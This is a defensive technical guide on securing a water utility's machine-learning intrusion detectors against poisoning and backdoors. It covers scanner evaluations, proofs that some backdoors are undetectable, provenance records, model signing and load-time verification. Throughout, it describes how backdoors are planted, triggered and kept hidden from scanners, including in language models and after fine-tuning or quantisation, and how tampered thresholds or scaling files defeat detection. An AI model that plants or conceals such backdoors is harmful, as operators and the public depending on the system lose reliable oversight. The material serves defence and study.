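| SCALE-UP (varies pixel brightness), best setting | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

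The perfect scores are probably optimistic, because the team chose its distance measure after trying many combinations on largely the same models. A harder test used 25 clean and 25 poisoned models from outside the reference set. For 15 of the poisoned models, the provider knew the method and had trained the model to imitate a clean one. The comparison on ordinary test images reached a J of only 0.48, even with 180 reference models. Artificial images, which the team generated from the suspect model to resemble possible backdoor content, raised J to 0.72, or 43 of 50 correct verdicts. With only 28 reference models, J averaged 0.68, so the larger set added little.

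The water company could not use this method on a finished product whose training data it has never seen. It could order a model trained on its own data, but if it can train 14 clean models for comparison, it could install one of those instead. Mystery shopping makes more sense for a regulator, or for a large customer that wants to check a provider before giving it bigger jobs. Berta and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly a hundred times that of training one model, though the tester can reuse the reference models as long as the test stays secret. A provider that suspects a test can deliver a clean model. A provider that saves money by training for fewer rounds than agreed may fail the test even though its model has no backdoor.

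### NIST's test rounds for TrojAI

TrojAI gives much broader evidence. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. They published some for development and kept the rest on isolated machines, where they ran the scanners that research teams submitted. The models included image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, along with 2,568 models in six cyber-security datasets.

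Trigger reconstruction and weight analysis did best. Trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful, especially as the models grew larger. Weight analysis resembles MNTD but uses the model's weights instead of its outputs. It trains a classifier on statistics of each layer's weights, such as the mean, spread and largest value, from models known to be clean or poisoned. This is fast, but it works best on small models and needs a set of reference models.

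Reese and colleagues report one weight-analysis scanner's results as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the scanner scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In three rounds on malware detection, the scanner's AUC was 0.99, 0.99 and 0.72.

The last figure is probably the most relevant to intrusion detection because, judging by the order of the rounds, it comes from classifiers that distinguish the traffic of hijacked computers from normal traffic. These classifiers were about 60 megabytes each, compared with 0.17 megabytes for the classifiers of PDF files in the first round. NIST also published only 48 models for development, compared with 120 for the PDF round. Each of these differences could have lowered the score.

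False positives were a problem throughout the programme. Clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and scanners often mistook these shortcuts or ordinary errors for backdoors. A flagged model still deserves investigation because attackers can exploit accidental patterns.

The scanners also generalised poorly. Teams had to do substantial work to adapt a method from images to text, and many scanners were very sensitive to the learning rate, the number of training rounds and the accuracy of the models under test. Before relying on a published AUC, the water company should try the scanner on several clean and deliberately backdoored models of the same type as the one it is buying. It could also combine scanners from different teams, which worked better than combining several from one team.

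An attacker may not need a trigger that works every time, and a scanner developed on reliable backdoors could miss a weaker one. The programme's evaluators tested this on two kinds of language model. For models that answer questions about a text, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. For larger general-purpose models, the four leading scanners had separated clean and poisoned models perfectly in the official test, but the worst of them did little better than guessing on 12 models chosen for weaker triggers. Twelve models is a small sample, but the result is a reason not to rely on one perfect score.

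If a scanner finds a backdoor, the buyer should usually reject the model instead of repairing it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They measure a repair by its fidelity, which is the share of the attack success rate it removes multiplied by the share of ordinary accuracy it preserves. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.10 and accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90 has a fidelity of 0.90 × (0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.85. The best reported fidelity was 0.97 for image classifiers but only 0.52 for language models.

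### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that scanning has a limit that better engineering cannot remove. The attacker is the service that trains the model. It gives the customer a working classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it make the classifier give the wrong answer by slightly changing almost any input. The paper's two main results differ in what the tester can see.

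In the first, the tester can only give the model inputs and observe its answers. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. The attacker adds a check for a valid digital signature within the input, and the classifier behaves normally unless it finds one. Without the signing key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This works for any classifier, but Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check from someone who reads the model's internals.

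In the second result, the tester has all the weights and the training data. It covers only certain networks with one hidden layer, where the trainer draws the first-layer weights at random and then leaves them unchanged. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, the proof assumes, as some modern encryption methods do, that certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. For another type, it assumes that finding a faint pattern in random data is hard. Under these assumptions, no efficient test can reliably distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one.

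"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs therefore rule out any practical scanner that detects all backdoors. A scanner can still detect many of them, because the theorem proves only that some backdoors are undetectable, and attackers may plant others. Most of the attackers in the earlier sections also have less power than the theorem requires. A labelling contractor or someone who uploads a poisoned dataset does not choose the random numbers or add a signature check to the network. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable, given existing statistical defences. Whether the second result extends to networks that adjust all their layers during training, as most do, also remains open.

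The water company should therefore give a clean scan much more weight if it worries about the vendor's data suppliers than if it suspects the vendor itself. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a defence that does not depend on detection, in which the vendor proves that it ran the agreed training procedure using random numbers that the customer supplied or can verify. Such proofs take considerably more computing than the training alone, and they do not suit a vendor hired for its expertise in designing the model.

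### Testing the model after adaptation

Companies usually change a downloaded model before installing it. They may train it further on their own traffic, replace its last layer or compress it to run on a smaller machine. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a 2026 study in which dormant backdoors evaded most of six published defences before anyone adapted the model.

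The company must therefore scan both the model it received and the exact adapted version it intends to install. It should repeat the scan after any later change to the weights. Scanning the received model first can save the company from adapting a bad one. If only the adapted version fails, the company should investigate both its own data and the original model, since either could be the cause.

If the company adapts the model by training it further on its own labelled traffic, it can also use that traffic to run the feature-level tests in the previous section, which it lacked the data for as a buyer. The extra training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, at roughly the same size, so that it gives the same answers but its weights do not change under the standard method of further training.

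### From image classifiers to detectors

The contest and the mystery-shopping study used only image classifiers, so their accuracy figures do not apply directly to the water company's models. The evidence applies best to supervised intrusion classifiers, because they also assign inputs to classes and TrojAI tested some of them.

However, many intrusion classifiers have only two classes, benign and malicious, which makes outlier detection difficult. With two masks, the median size is halfway between them, so both are equally far from it. The anomaly index in Neural Cleanse is then 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67 for both, whatever their sizes, and can never exceed 2. The entry by Nafisi and colleagues has a similar problem, because it sets aside the highest score and the one that remains is not enough to fit a distribution. For a two-class model, the company would need a cut-off based on reference models.

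Reconstructed triggers also need more interpretation because a scanner, like the search by feature in the previous section, can produce flow records that could not occur in real traffic. When NIST built its PDF models, it dealt with this problem by keeping only poisoned records that corresponded to valid files. A scanner for network traffic should check its reconstructed triggers in a similar way.

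This evidence applies less directly to an autoencoder trained on normal data, which has no classes and therefore no target class to search for or class margins to compare. Gradual poisoning doesn't leave a trigger either. But the company can still run the replayed attacks and the sweep of false offsets described earlier on a detector it has bought, because they need only the finished detector and trusted recordings. It would have no earlier approved version for comparison, so it would have to decide beforehand how large an offset the detector may miss.

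Weight analysis may be the easiest scanner to adapt, since it doesn't depend on classes and works best on small networks. If one autoencoder takes ten minutes to train, the company could train 120 reference models, the number NIST published for the PDF round, in 20 hours. But it would have to train them on data from its own plant, and the vendor probably used data from another plant. The scanner might then detect the difference between the plants instead of a backdoor.

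Trigger reconstruction could work if the company changes the goal of the search. It could take recorded attacks that raise an alert and look for a single small change that, applied to all of them, brings their scores below the threshold. Such a change can also stop a sound detector's alerts, because restoring the true tank level removes the anomaly. The search should therefore not change the falsified sensor or any equipment physically connected to it. If a small change to an unrelated sensor stops the alerts for several different attacks on the tank, the detector has learned a connection that the plant's design does not explain. This test is only a proposal, and the company would first need to try it on autoencoders it had backdoored itself.

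## Recording which data and code produced a model

Scanners that look for poisoning in a finished model miss some of it. A company can also act earlier, by recording exactly which files go into training and checking that nobody has changed them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, Microsoft Research, 2021) proposed a system for this called VAMP. It is now mainly of historical interest, but later tools use many of the same steps.

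### VAMP: checking the inputs before training

VAMP extends an earlier Microsoft system, AMP, which traces photographs and videos back to their publisher. Both rely on a manifest, a small file that describes an object, lists its hashes and carries its creator's signature. At the water company, VAMP would work like this:

1. The engineer who exports the sensor data hashes the readings and any labels, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs it. If an insider edits the stored export, or an intruder alters it in transit, its hash no longer matches.
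2. The team does the same for the training scripts, software packages and containers (bundles of a program and everything it needs to run). This exposes a library that somebody swapped after the team approved it.
3. Before training, the engineer verifies every signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifests. Training starts only if they all match.
4. After training, the engineer signs a manifest for the model, with pointers back to the manifests of its data and software. Users can then detect a substituted model file.

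VAMP also stores each manifest, or its hash, in a ledger that preserves the order of entries. A signature alone is weak evidence of when a manifest was signed, because the date comes from the signer's clock, which an attacker may have set. With the ledger, the company could notice a data manifest that was added after the model had supposedly trained on those data.

One hash for a whole file shows only that something in it changed. VAMP can also hash a file in chunks. If the company hashed each day's readings separately, it could tell which day's readings somebody had edited. Software can also check each batch of records as training uses it, which leaves less time for tampering between the check and the training. But developers often choose the batch size by experiment, so they need hashes for every size they might use. For 100,000 records, batches of 32, 64 and 128 would take 5,470 hashes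 in total, which is still little work for a computer.

Stokes and colleagues did not measure VAMP's overhead. They cite tests of the older system in *AMP* (2020), where the ledger comfortably handled the expected load of media files. Those tests are of little use for estimating the overhead of checking a training set.

The paper presents VAMP as a way to prevent poisoning and contrasts it with statistical detection, which produces both false alarms and misses. Comparing hashes is far more reliable, but it shows only whether a file has changed since somebody signed it, so readings that an attacker falsified at the sensor would pass all four steps.

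### A sample record for one detector

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what developers should record about a training run: the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware, times and output files. They wrote the list for language models, but nearly all of it applies to a detector. The water company also needs to record what it left out of the training data, how it labelled the rest and who approved the result. A short record might look like this:

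| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Tank detector, April 2026 version; file hash 7be2… |
| Data sources | Historian exports for January (51d0…), February (a83f…) and March (9c41…) |
| Collection dates | 1 January to 31 March 2026 |
| Automatic selection | Each month's detector removed the readings that raised an alert |
| Manual exclusions | 12 February, 02:00 to 05:30, pump maintenance, work order 318 |
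| Labels | None; all remaining readings count as normal |
| Code | Commit 4f7a…; container e60b… |
| Settings | Sequence length 10; 60 rounds of training; threshold 0.05 |
| Random seed | 20417 |
| Training machine | Train-02, one processor core |
| Parent model | None; training began from random weights |
| Evaluation | Frozen reference set, 40 of 40 attacks detected; smallest detectable offset 0.25 |
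| Approver | Control-room manager, 1 April 2026 |

A commit identifies one exact version of the code. The random seed is the number a program uses to generate its "random" choices, such as the starting weights.

When engineers exclude data from training, they can miss an attack or remove too much normal data. If an engineer removes every period when the tank was nearly full, the detector may raise false alarms whenever the tank fills. A work order number lets a reviewer check that the reason for an exclusion is genuine.

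Recording only a model's parent can also be misleading. The April version started from random weights, so it has no parent in the usual sense, but its record should still name the January, February and March versions because they selected its training data. VAMP's manifests already allow pointers to models that helped prepare the data.

Tan and colleagues suggest storing the seed and hardware details as hashes. This keeps them private, but nobody can repeat a training run from a hashed seed, so the company should also keep the original values.

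### Linking one step to the next

A record that one engineer fills in at the end shows only what that engineer claims. In-toto, a framework for securing software supply chains, instead produces a signed record of each step as it happens. Each record lists the hashes of the files that went into the step and the files that came out:

| Step | Hashes in | Hash out | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export | None | 9c41 | Historian |
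| Preparation | 9c41 | d27e | Data service |
| Training | d27e, 4f7a (code) | 7be2 | Training service |
| Packaging | 7be2 | 18c5 | Release service |

For simplicity, the table follows only the March export. Each output must appear as an input to the next step. If somebody replaces the prepared data before training, the hash in the training record will not match d27e. A separate signed plan, called a layout, lists the expected steps and who may sign each one, so an attacker cannot make the records match again by adding a step of their own.

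SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) builds on these records. It specifies what a record of a build should contain: who or what ran the build, the instructions and parameters, and the hashes of everything the build depended on (Enyedi, 2026, *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*). The water company could list its training set among those dependencies.

SLSA's build levels describe how hard the record is to forge. At level 1, a record exists, but anyone could have written it. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing key away from the people who run the builds. A higher level makes the recorded link between the training data and the model more trustworthy, but it does not measure the quality of the data.

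*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that applies the same idea to model training. Developers upload a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform runs the training and signs the records. Developers cannot run their own code on the platform, so a dishonest one cannot easily falsify the record. However, the prototype supports only approved TensorFlow workflows for classification and regression. A company with an unusual training script would have to wait for the platform's operators to check and add it.

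Creating and signing the records added an average of 0.35 to 0.39 seconds to each job, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3% of the shortest job and 0.2% of the longest. The jobs differed in the number of training rounds, however, and hashing a much larger dataset would take longer.

Vandendriessche and colleagues also acknowledge ways around the protection. An intruder who steals the platform's signing key can sign false records, and a flaw in the platform's interface might let someone train a model without creating a record.

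### What a bill of materials adds

An attestation covers one process, whereas an AI bill of materials lists all the datasets, models and software in the finished system, in a format that programs can read. If a library turns out to be malicious, a company that has these lists for all its products can search them for that library in minutes.

An AI bill of materials can refer to data without including it. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends including references to datasets, descriptions of how developers transformed them, and cryptographic links to the files. This suits a water company, which would not want to give outsiders a year of readings from its plant. But Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that a very detailed bill can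 help an attacker plan a targeted attack. The company could keep the full version and give outsiders a shorter one.

Many AI bills of materials contain too little to be useful. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an OWASP tool to generate bills for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public model hub. Every bill had the required basic fields, but only 39.35% named a dataset and 25.40% included any training settings. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of these descriptions were more than placeholder text.

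The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, but the score can be misleading. Half the bills scored at least 54.10 and only 39% named a dataset, so more than a tenth of all bills scored that high without naming one. A buyer should ignore the total and check for the specific fields it needs.

These results partly reflect the tool, which assembled the bills from public pages after the developers had finished. Several fields, including one for information about training, were empty in every bill, although at least some of the developers had very likely published something relevant. Developers who write their own bills could probably do much better.

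A complete bill can still be false. Batzolis and colleagues note that attackers may forge bills or alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data. A supplier might train an intrusion classifier on traffic of unknown origin and list a respected public dataset instead. If the supplier signs the bill, the signature shows who made the false statement, which may help in a contract dispute, but it does not show whether the statement is true. Comparing the listed hash with the public dataset doesn't help much either, because a match confirms only that the dataset exists. The buyer needs evidence from the training run, preferably signed by someone other than the supplier.

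A bill of materials is more useful when it also shows where each entry came from. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that marks entries as declared, inferred or unresolved, so a reviewer can see which ones are based only on the supplier's statements.

### Three claims that records can be mistaken for

Hashes, attestations and bills are easy to mistake for proof that a model is sound. There are really three separate claims, and each needs different evidence:

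| Claim | Evidence | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | A matching hash and a valid signature | An attacker stole the signing key |
| The file came from this process | Signed records whose hashes form an unbroken chain | An intruder controlled the training service and made it sign a false record |
| The process used sound data | Physical measurements and tests on a reference set | The measurement relied on the same falsified sensor, or the tests missed the fault |

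Provenance records can show that data hasn't changed since it was recorded and that a model was trained on it, but not that the data was accurate. Suppose a tank is 85% full while an attacker makes its sensor report 60%. The historian stores 60 and then hashes the export. Every later check will correctly confirm that the company trained its detector on the value 60.

Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this limit in their platform, which does not check the quality of data or the intent behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers mathematical proofs that a training run followed the agreed procedure, and calls such verification hollow without credible claims about the data.

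Records can still make unsound data easier to find. If the hashes match back to the historian, nobody edited the export later, so investigators can concentrate on the sensor, its cable and the historian. If the record lists each source separately, the company can also retrain the detector several times, leaving out one source each time. If the detector catches an attack only when the March export is left out, the March readings need a closer look, although a genuine change in the plant could have had the same effect.

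### Why retraining seldom gives identical weights

The company often can't verify a record by repeating the training and comparing the hashes of the two models. Tan and colleagues describe AI pipelines as non-deterministic, and a repeated run often gives different weights, so the hashes can differ even if the record is accurate. The check can work for ordinary software, because the same code and tools can produce exactly the same file.

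Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness. A network usually starts with random weights and is trained on data in random order. Recording the random seed makes these choices repeatable, provided that every program involved uses it.

Rounding is harder to control. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, which may not finish in the same order each time. Thousands of training steps can then turn tiny differences into visibly different weights. A new driver or library may also do the same calculation differently.

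A different hash after retraining is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The company can compare behaviour instead, although this could easily miss a backdoor. Suppose it trains the detector five times from the recorded data and code, and the smallest false offset each resulting model detects is between 0.24 and 0.26 times the normal range. An approved model with a value of 0.25 would fit the record, but one with 0.35 would need an explanation.

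The company can usually reproduce a small autoencoder's weights exactly if it trains the model on a single processor core each time, with the same seed, container and type of machine. Training this way takes longer, but if the retrained model's hash matches the approved model's, that is strong evidence that the recorded data and code produced the approved model, regardless of who signed the record.

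### Inferring lineage from the weights

A downloaded model may come with no usable record of the data and code that produced it. In 2026 the networking company Cisco released a free tool, described in *Model Provenance Kit*, that estimates whether two models share an origin by examining the models themselves. It works on transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

The kit first compares the models' architecture, which settles many cases within milliseconds. But models that different companies trained independently can have the same architecture, so in unclear cases it goes on to compare the weights in five ways. Three of these are fairly easy to picture:

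- The kit compares the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or parts of words. Their positions relative to each other are particular to one training run and survive further training.
- It compares the normalisation layers, which keep values in the network within a workable range and change little during further training.
- It compares samples of weights directly. Between independently trained models, the correlation should be close to zero.

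The other two comparisons cover the sizes of the embeddings and how the size of the weights varies from layer to layer. The kit combines all five comparisons into a score from 0 to 1, with 0.70 as the cut-off for a shared origin.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* reports 96.4% accuracy, 98.1% precision (the share of reported links that were real) and 94.6% recall (the share of real links that the kit found). The kit therefore missed three links and reported one false link. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a model from 12 layers to 4. Such changes could explain the missed links, but it is less clear why they would cause the kit to link two unrelated models.

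Even a low rate of false links matters if a company searches a large collection. Cisco provides fingerprints of about 150 base models, so at a rate of 1 in 56, comparing one unrelated model with all of them would produce two or three false links. The real rate may well be lower, since Cisco deliberately included difficult pairs, but a company should still investigate a match before accepting it. Cisco's listed cases also do not include a supplier who alters the weights to hide their origin.

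The kit is of little use for the water company's own detector, which is not a transformer and has no word embeddings. It would be more useful if the company adapted a downloaded language model to read maintenance logs. Even then, the kit could show only that the model was derived from a known one. If the original model later turned out to have a backdoor, the company would know to test its own version.

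### Tracing a bad source after an incident

Suppose the water company discovers in August that someone falsified a level sensor from 10 March to 22 April. Each month's detector trained on the three previous months of exports, and the detector in use each month selected the readings for that month's export. The records give this picture:

| Detector version | Exports used | Includes falsified readings | An affected detector selected some of the data |
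|---|---|---|---|
| March | December to February | No | No |
| April | January to March | Yes | No |
| May | February to April | Yes | Yes |
| June | March to May | Yes | Yes |
| July | April to June | Yes | Yes |
| August | May to July | No | Yes |

A search for the falsified exports would not flag the August version. But affected detectors selected its training data, and they may have accepted later readings that a sound detector would have rejected. The company should treat this version as suspect until it has been tested.

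The search should also cover other models, because an engineer may have used the March export to train a model that predicts pump failures. Searching for the export's hash finds exact copies of the file, even renamed ones, but not a dataset prepared from it, which has a different hash. To find that dataset and the models trained on it, the company has to follow the links between inputs and outputs. VAMP's manifests point only backwards, from a model or dataset to its sources. The company would therefore search its stored manifests for any that point to the March export, then for any that point to the files it just found, and so on until it finds nothing new.

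The March version is the last clean one, so the company can return to it while it trains a replacement. It should first test that version on recent trusted readings, because the plant may have changed since February and the detector may raise too many false alarms. It should also run the stored readings from April onwards through the March version, which may reveal attacks that the later detectors missed. To train the replacement, the company would leave out the falsified period and use the March version to select the later readings again.

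All of this depends on knowing when the falsification began, which the company has to establish from physical evidence such as manual measurements of the tank. If it turns out to have begun on 20 February, the March version is affected too, and the last clean version is February's. The company should therefore keep several old versions, along with their data and records.

Existing tools automate only part of this work. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave automatically linking bills into a full chain to future work. *Atlas* (2025), which describes another system for recording how developers build models, also leaves tracking dependencies between models that work together to future work. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit and provenance tools and found that many proposed designs or prototypes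 but fewer tested them in realistic production settings. The water company can run its own test before an incident by picking an old export at random, asking someone who did not build the system to list every model that depends on that export, and recording how long this takes and which models they miss.

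## Signing a model and checking it when it is loaded

After training, the company moves the detector from the training server, through a release service and a storage server, to a computer in the control room. A digital signature lets that computer detect changes made on the way, but only in the files the signature covers.

### What the package contains

The weights are useless without several smaller items, which usually sit in separate files:

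| Part of the package | Purpose | Possible effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the network reconstructs its input | The network reconstructs an attack accurately |
| Feature scaling | Converts each sensor's units to a common scale | A false reading looks closer to normal |
| Detection threshold and window | Decide which errors raise an alert | The detector ignores larger or longer errors |
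| Feature order | Shows which column belongs to which sensor | The detector reads one tank's level as another's |
| Run-time version | Names the libraries that run the model | The same weights give different results |

A small example shows how much the scaling and threshold matter. Suppose a level sensor measures from 200 to 1,200 mm. Using the values in its scaling file, the detector subtracts 200 and divides by 1,000, so 700 mm becomes 0.5. The true level is 700 mm, but an attacker makes the sensor report 1,000 mm, which becomes 0.8. For simplicity, assume the network infers the level from the pumps and valves and still reconstructs 0.5.

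| Package | Scaled false reading | Reconstruction | Error | Threshold | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Threshold changed | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.35 | No |
| Scaling changed | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 | No |

In the last row, somebody has replaced the divisor of 1,000 with 1,400. A genuine reading of 700 mm then becomes 0.36, with an error of 0.14, so normal operation raises no alert either. The control room operators would notice nothing as long as the tank stayed below 900 mm. The change hides only falsely high readings, but that may be all the attacker needs. The weights are intact in every row, so a signature on the weights alone would still be valid.

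*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this kind of partial signing and notes that signing the whole package and verifying it at run time would prevent the attack.

### One signature for the whole package

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a signature format for complete model packages in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with any type of model file. At the water company, the process would look like this:

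1. The release service calculates a hash of every file in the package.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the package itself unchanged.
4. The control-room computer verifies the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. It loads the detector only if they all match.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, advises against signing each file separately. Otherwise, an attacker could combine April's weights with an older, higher threshold, and both files would pass the signature check. The paper also suggests that model hubs could reject packages containing files not listed in the manifest. The company should do the same, because its loading program might load an extra library from the folder.

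The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, since an insider could change the model between training and publication. It also considers it worthwhile to sign again at publication. The water company's training service already signs a record containing the hash of the weights, so the release service should check the weights against that record before it signs the package.

### Keys and identities

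Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lets developers sign models without long-lived keys, which an intruder could steal. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the training job proves its identity to a certificate authority using a token from a login service. It receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, and Sigstore stores the signature and certificate in a transparency log. The log entry lets recipients verify the signature after the certificate has expired. By checking the log, the company can also find unauthorised signatures made in its name.

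The recipient must specify whose signature to accept. An attacker can obtain a valid certificate for their own identity, so a program that accepted any valid Sigstore signature would also accept the attacker's.

Plant control networks often have no internet connection, which makes this method harder to use. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that verification needs access to Sigstore's public services, and that isolated systems can use ordinary keys or certificates instead. OMS supports both, as well as private Sigstore installations. For a company with one release service and one control room, the simplest option is probably to keep the signing key in a hardware device that signs without revealing the key.

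### Who signs, and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. An undated page on NVIDIA's development practices says only that the company has started signing models and aims to sign them all eventually. The catalogue marks each version as signed or unsigned, so buyers should check the one they want. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS specification, reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is also adopting it.

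Fewer organisations seem to have automated the signature check when a model is loaded. NVIDIA's software containers for running models compare checksums automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* leaves the signature check to the customer, who has to download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then run a separate tool. The automatic comparison won't detect a tampered model if the attacker can also replace the expected checksum. The water company should get the supplier's certificate once, through a channel it trusts, and keep its own copy. If it downloaded a new certificate with every model, an attacker who controlled the download site could replace that too.

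### When the installed model is a converted copy

Engineers often quantise a model, storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits on a smaller computer. A 4-bit format has only 16 codes. In a simple version, a block of weights shares one scale, and the converter replaces each weight with the code that, multiplied by the scale, comes closest to it. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.137 becomes code 3, which stands for 0.15. The converted file has a different hash, so the original signature does not cover it.

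The publisher of a language model usually signs the full-precision weights, while somebody else converts them and distributes the smaller file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether outsiders could check such conversions. They took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on ordinary computers, and excluded two that had no weight file. None of the other 198 had enough recorded information to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

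This result overstates the problem. No file could pass on its metadata alone, because GGUF has no field for the environment in which the converter was built, such as the compiler and processor type. The model descriptions did not give this information either, although 19 named the release of the conversion software. The original weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 repositories. A verifier can also guess the environment, and Liu and Tsai reproduced the main file of at least three repositories without a record of it.

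They then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories with unusually good documentation:

| Information used | Exact copies on an x86 processor | Exact copies on an Arm processor |
|---|---|---|
| Model description only | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Description, precision of each part and rounding setting | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The precision matters because a "4-bit" model may keep some parts at higher precision, and the descriptions did not list those parts. The rounding setting, called floating-point contraction, determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. If it rounds the product 1.0201 to 1.02 before subtracting, the result is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the result is 0.0001. The converter uses such calculations to choose its scales, so a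 tiny difference can change both the scale and the codes.

With default settings, the two types of processor produced different files in three of the four formats tested, but all four matched when contraction was off. Quality hardly changed, with perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, rising from 10.744 to 10.750, within the margin of error. The file that failed on both processors came from an older release that adapts to the exact processor, and Liu and Tsai could not match it with any of six configurations.

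Some conversions also use calibration data, which show how much each weight matters. When the team recalculated these data from the same text, the values differed slightly, which changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. The verifier therefore needs the original calibration file.

Only an exact match is reliable when a verifier checks a model. If the environment is unknown, about two million small, evenly spread changes could pass as rounding in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Targeted edits also changed the model's answers to two test prompts, and every statistical check used in the study missed the edits.

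Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a manifest identifying the original weights, the conversion settings, the calibration data, the environment and the other files. Independent parties would repeat the conversion and publish their results in a log that nobody can edit undetected, and users would consult the log. A signature on the converted file alone isn't enough, because a dishonest converter can also validly sign a tampered copy. They also want the main GGUF conversion program, llama.cpp, to turn contraction off by default. In September 2026 that change was still awaiting acceptance.

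The study covers language models and one conversion program, so its figures do not apply to detectors. But the water company would have the same gap if it signed its detector before quantising it. The company can close the gap more easily because it controls both steps. It can convert the detector, repeat the conversion on a second machine, compare the hashes and sign the package containing the converted version. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that every round of fine-tuning, quantisation or pruning requires new hashes and a new signature.

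Like any adapted model, the converted detector needs its own tests and scans. Rounding the weights could lower an attack's error from 0.21 to 0.19, so a detector with a threshold of 0.20 would miss it. Repeating the conversion would not reveal a backdoor that becomes active only after quantisation, because an untampered conversion reproduces it exactly.

### Where the check takes place

Larger organisations often run models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and manages programs across many servers. Each program arrives in a container image. Its launch instructions can identify the image by its hash, so Kubernetes can check the image's signature before starting the program. However, the model is often not in the image. KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes, commonly downloads the model from separate storage after the signature check, so the check does not cover it.

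Kliukovkin, who contributes to KServe, concludes that the check should be done by a component that can link the approved hash to the files that arrive. If the company packs the model into a container image, Kubernetes can check it before launch. If the model is stored separately, only the component that downloads it can check it. Kliukovkin has proposed adding OMS verification to that component, but the design was still under review when the paper appeared.

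The paper measures the cost of hashing on one server:

| Model size | Download only | Hashing during download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added practically no time because the disk and network were slower than the hash calculation. Hashing the 140 GB model afterwards added 53% to the time, since the server had only 32 GB of memory and had to read the model from disk again. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to verify the signature itself, but that time doesn't depend on the model's size.

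At 140 GB, a model packed into a container image took about twice as long to start the first time as one stored separately (4,586 seconds against 2,319). Later starts on the same server took only 11.7 seconds because the server kept a copy, whereas separate storage required another download of about 40 minutes.

How the control-room computer handles a failed check matters as much as where the check runs. If the signature is missing or the verification program crashes, the computer should refuse the new detector, because an attacker who can replace a package can also delete its signature. Kliukovkin proposes a warning-only mode for a limited transition period, but says it gives no protection. Refusal lets an attacker block an update by damaging the file, so the company should keep the current detector running until a valid package arrives.

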